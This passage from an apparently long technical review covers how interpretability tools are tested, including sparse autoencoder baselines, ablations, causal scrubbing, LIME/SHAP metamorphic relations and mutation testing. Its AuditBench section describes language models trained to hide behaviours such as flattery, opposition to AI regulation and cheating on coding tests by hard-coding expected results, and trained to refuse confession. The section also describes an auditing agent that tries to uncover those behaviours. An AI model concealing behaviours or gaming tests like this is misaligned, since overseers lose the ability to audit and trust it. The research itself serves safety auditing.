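The high probing score for fixed random directions is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a judgment of the autoencoders themselves. That seems right, because a measure that gives similar scores to learned and random directions can't show whether the learned ones are correct.

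### Tests that separate trained from random features

Some tests do distinguish trained autoencoders from ones with fixed random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They tested whether editing a few features could have the same effect as swapping in the activations from a prompt with different names, and the trained autoencoders did markedly better. The task is narrow, but researchers already knew which information the model uses for it, so they could say in advance what a successful edit should do.

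Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, removed single features from Gemma-2-2B and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed relative to the size of the edit. Features from a trained autoencoder had 2.1 times the effect of features from an untrained one, but only about 1.2 times the effect of features from one whose directions could move only slightly. Two comparisons varied only how far the directions could move. Their ratios were 1.11 and 1.36, and the 1.11 was compatible with no difference. Noël trained on 12 million tokens and Korznikov and colleagues on 500 million, so longer training might give a different ratio.

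A tool's output can also change greatly under randomization and still be wrong. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) describes a method that counts how many features affect a model's output. The method counted 328 with a trained autoencoder, 225 with random directions and 3,040 with a random encoder, which activates nearly every feature, so the count clearly depends on what the autoencoder learned. But in a toy model with 50 planted directions that affect the output, the method's features matched none of them.

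The measures themselves need testing against known answers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an audit that used artificial data to build an ideal autoencoder with the true directions and strengths. On one popular measure, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the ideal one.

### Removing and adding components

If a tool reports that a component contributes to an answer, removing the component should change the answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that features chosen by correlation can fail this test badly. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

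They picked this example afterward as an illustration, but the overall results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the score of the right answer in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for linear probes. This is probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when the feature is active only on earlier tokens.

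A correlation describes only the information in a layer, so the removal test is fair only to tools that claim to report contributions, or to people who treat correlations as contributions.

The tester also has to decide where in the text to measure the effect. Researchers usually choose the token where the feature is most active, but which token that is depends on the autoencoder. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting point, so that each feature had a counterpart in the others. Between any two of them, only about 14% of features in Gemma-2-2B were most active at the same token. When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, nearly all of the apparent differences in which features mattered disappeared.

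Adding an unused component gives a clearer prediction. For example, a tester can copy an important attention head and set the copy's output weights to zero. The copy attends to the same tokens as the original but has no effect on the rest of the network. A tool that classifies heads by which tokens they attend to will list both, which is correct if the tool is only meant to describe attention. A circuit finder must include the original and leave out the copy.

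Suppose a head contributes 2 to the score of the right answer, and the tester splits it into two identical heads, each with half of the original's output weights. The network still computes the same function, but each head now contributes 1. A circuit finder that keeps only components contributing at least 1.5 will drop both, even though the network depends on the pair as much as it did on the original head.

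### When an edit does more or less than intended

Removing a component may have no effect because another one takes over. Suppose component A outputs 1 whenever a certain name appears in the prompt, component B outputs ReLU(1 − A), and the network adds the two. When the name appears:

| Removed | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

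Removing either component alone leaves the sum unchanged, so a tester might wrongly conclude that a tool is mistaken when it correctly names A as the source of the answer. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 on prompts like the one about Mary and John and found backup attention heads that become more active when the main ones are removed. Testers can look for such compensation by removing components in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of components. They can also measure an earlier component's direct effect by removing it while holding the later components at their original activations. In the example, removing A while holding B at 0 lowers the sum from 1 to 0.

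An edit can also disrupt more than intended. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it, giving a result between −1 and 1. Setting the neuron to zero changes the result to −10, which never occurred in training, and this may disrupt behavior unrelated to the neuron. Replacing the activation with its average of 10 removes the variation but keeps the result within its usual range. Some published measurements use zero and others use the average, so their results aren't directly comparable.

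Randomizing weights is a much larger edit with the same problem. It destroys what the network learned, but it may also change the typical size of activations in every later layer. Heap and colleagues therefore drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Their autoencoders behaved more similarly on the trained model and these randomized networks than on the trained model and its weights from before training.

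### Networks with a known mechanism

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, avoids some of these problems by building a network from scratch. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might calculate, for each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Since Tracr assigns each step to a specific attention head or MLP, a tester can compare a circuit finder's report with the correct circuit.

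Tracr's networks are unusually tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream, so there is no superposition. A tool could do well on them and still fail on a trained model. It could also do badly for reasons that don't matter in practice, for example because its settings suit the denser weights that training produces.

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to implement known circuits. During training, they replaced some of each transformer's activations with those from another input, made the matching replacement in the circuit, and penalized the transformer if the two outputs differed. They also penalized it if components outside the circuit affected its output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

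The second penalty helps with the problem Méloux and colleagues found in their small XOR networks, where many different circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly. If components outside the planted circuit have no effect, a tool that reports a circuit made of them is wrong. There may still be several valid descriptions of what happens inside the planted circuit. Also, people were able to write down the planted circuits, which may not be possible for most mechanisms in a large language model.

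### Models trained to hide a behavior

Researchers can't yet specify every step of a mechanism in a large model, but they can train the model to have a chosen behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another is to express skepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws.

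They installed each behavior in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment or a stronger method that also penalized confessions. This gives four versions of the model for each behavior.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to find the behavior in each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most setups it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

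| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many simulated user messages from the model | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies with a prescribed beginning | 51.6% |
| Chat and a version of the model steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations. Five interpretability tools did help on models that learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on demonstrations, and they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

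These rates measure how well an agent did with a tool, not whether the tool's report was right. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", a good clue that agents didn't follow up properly. In other cases, tools raised the success rate. Agents identified one version of the model that opposes AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better, so the success rates from February 2026 may already be too low.

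To use AuditBench as a metamorphic test, one would also run the same agent on the original model. The agent might include flattery in a list of ten guesses whether or not anyone had installed it, so only a difference between its guesses for the two models would show that it had detected the edit.

A more serious concern is that installed behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model's representations in ways that are easy to read. Tools may also pick up traces of the training data instead of the behavior. When the agent asked the model that favors Anthropic's researchers to generate user messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like those in its training conversations. A behavior that developed gradually over ordinary training might leave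 no such trace.

If a tool detects a behavior itself, it should do about equally well whether the model learned the behavior from documents or from demonstrations, so comparing the two gives a partial check. The tool that has the model continue texts fails this check. It reached 82.6–86.6% on models trained on documents, which are themselves texts to continue, but brought only modest gains on models trained on demonstrations, and almost none when those models also had the stronger training against confession.

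## Comparing explanations with behavior and with each other

Without changing the network, a tester can also check whether a report's implications hold. If a tool scores feature A higher than feature B, then disturbing A should usually change the output more than disturbing B. A tester can also give the same network to two tools and compare their reports, just as compiler testers compare two compilers on the same program. Both kinds of test depend on what the reports mean, as two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, illustrate.

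### What LIME and SHAP measure

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can explain a prediction from any model without looking inside it:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give the copies closest to the original the most weight.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted results and report its coefficients as the scores.

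Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no such formula may fit well if the model is highly non-linear even near the input.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the input's features one at a time. It measures how much the expected prediction changes when each feature is revealed. Because this change can depend on the order, a feature's score is its average change over all orders. The scores add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one.

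Suppose a model computes 2a + b, where a and b are independent, vary equally and both average 5. The input is a = 6 and b = 9.

| | Feature a | Feature b |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (fitted to the raw values) | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Effect of raising the feature by 1 | 2 | 1 |

Both methods are working correctly, even though they rank the features differently. LIME ranks *a* first because the output is more sensitive to it, while SHAP ranks *b* first because *b* is further from its average and so accounts for more of this prediction.

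### Five relations for feature scores

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tests LIME and SHAP with five metamorphic relations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may reach their predictions in different ways. Using a group allows relations between models as well as within a single model.

They trained 85 candidate models on each of two datasets, one on house prices in California (8 features) and one on the quality of red wine (11 features). The candidates ranged from linear formulas to small neural networks. They kept every model whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. All of these combine many decision trees. Spieker and colleagues then computed scores for 50 inputs per dataset, shifted features by a fixed amount and checked the following:

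1. **Faithfulness:** shifting the feature with the highest score changes the prediction more than shifting the one with the lowest.
2. **Shared top feature:** if two models have the same top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction.
3. **Different top features:** if two models have different top features, each responds more strongly to its own than the other model does.
4. **Irrelevant features:** shifting a feature with a score near zero has little effect on the prediction or the explanation.
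5. **Proportionality:** if the top score is twice the second, shifting the top feature has about twice the effect.

| Violations | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Shared top feature | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Different top features | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Irrelevant features | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
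| Proportionality | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores, used as a baseline, had no correlation with the features' actual effects and failed the test of irrelevant features every time. On houses, the rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, and on wine it was about 0.3 for both. SHAP and LIME therefore provide information about the models, though much less for wine, where many of the chemical measurements are correlated.

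The high violation rates when top features differ are about what chance would produce. A pair passes only if two comparisons hold, one for each model, so 75% of pairs would fail if each comparison had an independent 50% chance of holding. Spieker and colleagues conclude that when SHAP gives equally good models different top features, the difference often comes from SHAP rather than the models.

This may overstate SHAP's errors, because near-ties can also cause violations. Suppose shifting a and b changes one model's prediction by 3.0 and 2.9, respectively, and another's by 4.0 and 4.1. A correct tool would name a for the first model and b for the second. But the second model responds more strongly to a than the first does, so these correct answers violate the relation as stated.

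### Why a violation may not be a fault

Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate and don't assume that the explanation method has failed. A method can produce violations even when its scores are correct. For the model 2a + b, SHAP correctly gives b twice the score of a, but shifting b changes the output half as much as shifting a, so SHAP violates both faithfulness and proportionality. The shifts measure sensitivity, which is close to what LIME estimates but different from what SHAP does. This may partly explain why LIME did better on proportionality for houses.

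The test of irrelevant features has a different problem. Some feature always comes last in a ranking, even if all of them matter, and a low-ranked feature may still matter in combination with others. The shifts can also produce unrealistic inputs, such as a chemical composition that no real wine has. Spieker and colleagues chose the size of the shifts from preliminary experiments and acknowledge that it affects the results.

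A lack of violations can be misleading too. LIME gave the two models in a pair different top features in only 3% of pairs for houses and fewer than 1% for wine, compared with 10% and 12% for SHAP. One feature may dominate in all 27 wine models, or LIME may average out real differences between models, because its formula summarizes a model's behavior over a whole neighborhood of inputs.

LIME could add to this effect because, by default, it sorts each feature's values into four bins before fitting the formula. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that the explanation then depends only on which bins the input falls into. If two models respond differently to small changes within a bin, LIME's explanations largely won't reflect the difference.

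Spieker and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. Testers could find out by adding a model built to rely on a different feature and checking whether LIME names that feature. A tool that named the same feature for every model would never violate the relation about different top features, because the relation would never apply. Testers should therefore always report how often a relation applied.

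Spieker and colleagues credit Fan and colleagues (2022) with a first attempt to test explanations this way. Fan and colleagues took photographs in which a network had detected an object, then added or removed other objects or simplified the background. They required the saliency map for the original object to stay the same. Of the seven methods they tested, GradCAM was the most reliable. This relation can also raise false alarms. A network may recognize a boat partly by the water around it, and a correct map should then change with the background.

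### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Explanations of a mechanism make more detailed predictions than feature scores do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns these predictions into a test. An explanation implies which activations one could swap between inputs without affecting the network's behavior.

Suppose a network should output "true" if the first or second of three numbers is greater than 3. According to the explanation, unit A computes whether the first number is greater than 3. A's activations on (5, 1, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable, because both first numbers are greater than 3. The tester runs the network on (5, 1, 7) but inserts A's activation from (8, 0, 4). If A actually computes whether the first number is greater than 6, the swap may change the output, which would count against the explanation. If a component is irrelevant according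 to the explanation, the tester can insert its activation from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once, at random, and measures how much of the network's performance survives, where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance with shuffled labels. Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial versions preserved 88% and 84%. The full version, whose more specific claims permitted more swaps, preserved 72%. For attention heads that pick up patterns from a prompt, a simple explanation preserved only 35% and a revised one preserved 86%.

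An incorrect explanation can still pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation may also leave out a component that works against the behavior. The swaps may then disable that component and make the explanation look better than it is.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote in comments on the post that these results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on many toy models and had largely confirmed an explanation of how one of them does modular addition.

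### Whether a feature responds to similar text

If the texts that activate a sparse autoencoder feature all mention watermelons, the feature should also respond to a new sentence about watermelons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this relation on thousands of features:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature.
2. Have a language model write ten new texts like them, without giving it a label for the feature.
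3. Run the new texts through the network and the autoencoder.
4. Record the share that activates the feature, which they call its sensitivity.

Leaving out the label matters because a feature could otherwise fail the test merely because someone had described it badly.

Most features did well, but in an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, 82 of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were the problem, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with unrelated texts and texts that had activated it. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

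One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because the autoencoder has a separate algebra feature, and activating both would raise the sparsity penalty. This is a problem in practice if someone relies on a "harmful requests" feature to detect every harmful request.

Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000. These averages cover only features that were common enough to test and that still responded to shortened texts, which were 21% of the features in the largest autoencoders and 49% in the smaller ones.

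### When two tools disagree

Compilers share a language definition, but interpretability tools usually have no equivalent. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners it interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. (Whether one tool gives similar reports for different models is a separate question, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out.)

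Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these conflicts to five choices that underlie attribution methods, often without users noticing, including what the input is compared with and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods answer different questions.

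Even two SHAP programs can disagree without either having a bug. Suppose a model receives a person's height in both centimeters and inches, ignores the inches, and outputs the height in centimeters. For someone 10 centimeters taller than average, one version of SHAP assigns 10 to centimeters and 0 to inches because it treats the two features as if they could vary separately. Another version accounts for the fact that knowing the inches reveals the centimeters, and assigns 5 to each. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that SHAP's method for decision trees comes in these two versions, and that users generally leave the choice to the software's default.

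Comparing tools makes more sense when they are supposed to compute the same quantity. Lundberg and Lee proved that two methods give the same SHAP scores: averaging each feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, and fitting a linear regression with certain weights. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so a tester can compute the exact scores and compare them with the output of a faster program that samples subsets. If the assumptions and settings are the same, any difference beyond sampling error is a bug.

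Random variation can also make one tool look more robust than another. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used SHAP and LIME to explain the same income model's predictions before and after replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket. SHAP's score for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs with all six versions of the brackets, while LIME's did so with only two. But LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when nothing had changed, which made real changes harder to detect.

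Patel also proves that, for SHAP, using age brackets is equivalent to explaining the original model for people with slightly different ages, so a changed score may be correct. This equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, so the two tools weren't solving quite the same problem.

### One circuit finder with many settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* measures how much reports can differ when the model, task and software stay the same. It uses GPT-2 small and prompts like the one about Mary and John. The experiment varied seven settings, including the search method, what to put in place of a removed component, and how to score a circuit. Every option came from published software. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, a bug that can be detected without any comparison. The other six gave 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

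The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of all the connections that appeared in either one. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and where in the network it mostly lies. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the mechanism in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
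|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Circuits chosen with the same scoring measure | 59.4% |
| Circuits of equal size, comparing only their location | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of equal size, comparing only their location | 38.2% |

Much of the disagreement is therefore a difference in size, which depends on the analyst's cutoff. At equal size, the circuits agree more often than random ones, but they still differ in location in over a quarter of cases.

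Very different circuits might still do the same job, so the study also checked whether they got the same prompts right. Raw agreement can be misleading because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts will agree on about 90.5% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. After correcting for this, agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the circuits aren't interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism.

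However, many of these circuits may not describe any mechanism well. About a third contain only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and circuits at the low end got only 51% of prompts right, about what guessing between the two names would give. Compiler testers discard invalid programs before comparing outputs, and it would be reasonable to discard circuits that can't do the task. Some disagreement would probably remain, because even among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57% of pairs gave different statements. The study covers one small model and one task, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

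The study proposes that companies use a circuit as evidence for regulators only if nearly all defensible settings lead to the same statement. Its loosest threshold is 80% of settings, about twice the share that led to the most common statement.

### Different neurons with the same effect

Two tools can also identify different components and both be right. Méloux and colleagues showed this for tiny networks, and Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar," a model has to work out that the main character is Simba.

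For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about who the main character is. This made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". The same method worked for 28 of 32 model-question pairs, while replacing 12 random neurons never worked. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

| Model | Neurons in the smallest sufficient subset | Questions with two sufficient subsets that share no neuron |
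|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1–6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1–8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1–7 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly favored the right answer, compared with 4 of the 13 where it favored it more strongly. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so there may be other sufficient subsets elsewhere in the network.

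If two tools report different subsets of neurons, a tester can check each subset separately by replacing its neurons' activations and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

The choice of replacement matters, though. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a smaller model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because these neurons are about equally active on every question. Together, the results suggest that the model depends on these neurons being active, but give no sign that they carry information about the particular city, even though the zeroing result alone would normally count as good evidence that they help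 the model recall the capital.

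## How much a passed test establishes

A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness, so a genuine violation proves that the tool is wrong somewhere. Because the condition isn't sufficient, a tool can pass and still be wrong.

Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, give a good example of how much consistency and correctness can differ. They tested neural networks that approximate the calculation of how much each generator on a power grid should produce. Their 13 relations rewrite the description of a grid without changing the grid itself, for instance by renumbering its connection points. They compared two trained networks with untrained copies that had random weights, and measured how far each network's answer moved after a rewrite. The trained network's answer moved further in 55 of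 60 comparisons for one network and 50 of 58 for the other. This doesn't make the untrained networks better. Peng and Nair point out that a random network can look consistent because its outputs hardly vary at all.

In another experiment, four networks trained on both original and rewritten grids all became more consistent in the median case, but every prediction evaluated still violated the grid's physical equations or operating limits.

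### Three useless tools

Interpretability tools can also pass tests without being any good. Take the earlier network with two ReLU neurons that contribute 2 and 3 to the output. A correct tool would report those two scores. Here are three useless tools:

- The constant tool gives every neuron a score of 1, whatever the network.
- The reversing tool first rewrites the network in a standard form, by scaling each neuron's incoming weights to the same length and sorting the neurons by a fixed rule. It then computes the correct contributions but hands them out in reverse order, so that the most important neuron gets the lowest score. Here it reports 3 and 2.
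- The hash tool runs the network on ten fixed inputs and converts the rounded outputs into a short code such as "a91f". A hash is a calculation that scrambles its input, so that any change produces an unrelated code.

| Test | Constant tool | Reversing tool | Hash tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons: the report should stay the same | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Renumber the neurons: each score should move with its neuron | Passes | Passes | No scores to check |
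| Randomize the weights: the report should change | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Double neuron 1's outgoing weight: its score should double and neuron 2's should stay the same | Fails | Fails | No scores to check |

The reversing tool passes the first two tests because it first rewrites each network in a standard form. Two networks that differ only in the numbering and scaling of their neurons become identical in this form, so the tool's later steps give the same result for both. Like averaging over a symmetry, this rewriting would let any tool pass the two tests, but it can't correct a mistake in the later steps.

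The hash tool gives the same result after any reparameterization because the outputs stay the same. Its result changes after any edit that changes the outputs on its ten inputs, whether the edit randomizes the weights, removes an important component or installs a new behavior. The tool is quite good at detecting that a network has changed, but it doesn't explain anything about the network.

A program could easily use "a91f" as the seed for random scores and assign them to the neurons in their standard order. The result would look like an ordinary report and pass the first three tests, even if nobody would mistake the code itself for an explanation.

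### Relations that predict a particular change

The last test in the table is harder to pass because it specifies where the report should change and by how much. Doubling neuron 1's outgoing weight raises its contribution from 2 to 4 and leaves neuron 2's at 3. The reversing tool now reports 3 for neuron 1, the same as before, and 4 for neuron 2, double its earlier score, so it clearly fails the test.

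Passing a test establishes more when the relation being tested rules out more wrong reports. Suppose a tester plants a mechanism in one of a network's 144 attention heads and asks a tool which head contains it. A tool that picks a head at random has a 1 in 144 chance of being right, and about a 1 in 21,000 chance of being right for two networks in a row. If the tester only requires the report to change after the mechanism is planted, the same tool will pass nearly every time.

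Relations that predict a direction fall in between. "Neuron 1's score should go up" rules out the constant tool and the reversing tool, but random scores would satisfy it about half the time. Such tests are still useful because random scores would pass ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

Even an exact prediction can miss a scaling error. A tool that doubles every score would report 4 and 6 before the edit and 8 and 6 after it, which satisfies the relation. The program that returned twice the sine satisfied some identities in a similar way. Here a tester can also require the scores to add up to the network's output, which is 5.

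### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose a tool violates a relation on a fraction p of inputs. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If p were higher, n trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. So after n trials without a violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n. This upper bound is about 1% after 300 such trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. An upper bound of 1% with 99% confidence requires 459 trials without a violation.

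The trials have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Peng and Nair took three scenarios from each grid and applied three random versions of each rewriting to every scenario. That gives nine comparisons per relation, but they count only the three scenarios as independent. If all nine comparisons were clean and independent, the violation rate would be at most 28%, but three clean trials allow a rate of up to 63%. Similarly, rotating one language model 300 times gives good evidence about that model but very little about others.

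The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If a tester draws 300 small image classifiers, the bound does not cover large language models. A violation rate of 1% or less may still be too high. The hidden counterexamples used to test neural network verifiers occupied such a small part of the input region that random sampling would almost never have found them.

More importantly, the bound applies to the violation rate, not the error rate. A tool that returns the same output for every input never violates an invariance relation, but it is almost always wrong. Each violation means that at least one of the source and follow-up outputs is wrong, so the violation rate can't exceed the sum of the error rates on source and follow-up inputs. If 10% of trials show a violation, the tool must be wrong on at least 5% of the source inputs or at least 5% of the follow-up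 inputs. But if no trials show a violation, the error rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Planting faults in the tool

Mutation testing is another way to find out how much a pass establishes. It checks whether the tests detect faults added to the tool on purpose. A program makes a small change to the tool's code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests on the changed copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Some changes don't affect what the tool does, so even perfect tests may score below 100%.

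Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, used mutants to compare metamorphic relations with a full test oracle. They tested five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, for tasks such as multiplying matrices and packing items into several knapsacks. Computer science students with no testing experience proposed relations after three hours of training, and 99 of these were valid and distinct. A tool generated 4,733 mutants. The original programs served as the oracle, so any difference from their output counted as a detected fault.

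The result is a score that compares three ways of testing:

(faults found with relations − faults found from crashes alone) / (faults found with the oracle − faults found from crashes alone)

A score of 0 means that the relations added nothing to watching for crashes, and 1 means that they did as well as the oracle. With all of a program's relations together, the scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.18. (Scores above 1 are possible because the relations also generated new test inputs, some of which exposed faults that the oracle's inputs missed.)

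Single relations varied much more. Nineteen of the 99 scored at least 0.9 on their own, and 14 scored below 0.1. On average, three to six arbitrarily chosen relations were enough to reach 0.9. Liu and colleagues also asked four experienced testers to group similar relations. In 14 of 20 combinations of tester and program, relations picked from different groups found significantly more faults, and did so more reliably, than relations picked at random. The relations also exposed three real bugs in the original published programs, and the researchers fixed these bugs before creating the mutants.

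This is encouraging for small programs with a clear specification. Liu and colleagues explain it by analogy with polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at most at three points, so checking a few points will almost certainly tell them apart. But the argument assumes that a faulty program computes something of the same general kind as the correct one. Mutation testing makes a similar assumption, since every mutant is a working program with one small change.

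None of the three useless tools is a correct tool with a small coding error, so a high mutation score wouldn't show that the tests can detect them. The original interpretability tool may also be useless, in which case the mutants only show how well the tests detect changes to its current behavior.

Testers could still use mutation testing to choose which relations are worth running. Suppose a mutant of a circuit finder lists the attention heads of layer 5 under the numbers of layer 6. It will pass every rotation test, just as a correct circuit finder would. A tester could detect the mutant by removing the head at the top of the list and checking whether the model's answer changes as much as the head's score implies.

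### Code that only one of the two runs executes

Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run on every mutant. Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2026), in *Metamorphic Coverage*, propose a cheaper measure. They give the example of a program that should return the difference between two numbers, ignoring the sign. If x is greater than y it correctly returns x − y, but otherwise it returns y − x + 1, which is 1 too high. Consider two relations:

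- Swapping the numbers shouldn't change the result. The program returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), so this relation exposes the bug.
- Adding the same amount to both numbers shouldn't change the result. The program returns 2 for (2, 3) and 2 again for (6, 7), so this relation misses it.

Ordinary code coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute, can't distinguish these relations, because with suitable inputs both reach every line. But swapping sends the two runs down different branches, while adding a constant sends them down the same one. Metamorphic coverage therefore counts only the lines that exactly one of the two runs executes, which is (A ∪ B) − (A ∩ B) if A and B are the sets of lines executed in each run. It then combines these lines over all pairs of tests.

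Ba and colleagues looked at 64 bugs that metamorphic testing had found in databases, solvers and a compiler. For 50 of them, the developers' fix changed code that only one of the two runs had executed. Metamorphic coverage also correlated better with the number of bugs than line coverage did (for the database SQLite, 0.94 against 0.71). Measuring it took an average of three and a half hours of processor time per program, compared with 52 days for mutation testing, although one solver that kept hanging accounts for most of that time.

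Database tests guided by the measure found an average of 6.2 bugs in 24 hours, compared with 4.4 for tests guided by ordinary coverage. A method designed specifically for databases found 6.5.

Metamorphic testing had already caught all 64 bugs, so the study provides little evidence about the bugs such testing misses. As Ba and colleagues note, a pair of runs can also expose a bug while executing the same lines, for instance if one of two additions overflows. They never saw this in their evaluation, but it would be normal for a reparameterization test, because a rotated network usually makes an interpretability tool run the same code on different numbers. Metamorphic coverage would then be close to zero even for rotations like Karasan's, which changed most of the component counts. The metric would have to compare something other than lines of code to be useful for such tests.

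The study also gives mutation scores for large programs, and they are far lower than one might expect from Liu and colleagues' results. With 100 pairs of tests, each relation killed only 1.6% to 2.6% of the mutants in two databases. This is largely because the tests executed only 20% to 23% of the code, and a test can't detect a fault in code it never runs. Longer campaigns would do better, but a few hundred clean trials on a large tool shouldn't count as equivalent to a full oracle.

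### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a metamorphic test for linear functions. Passing it establishes that a program is nearly correct, at least in form.

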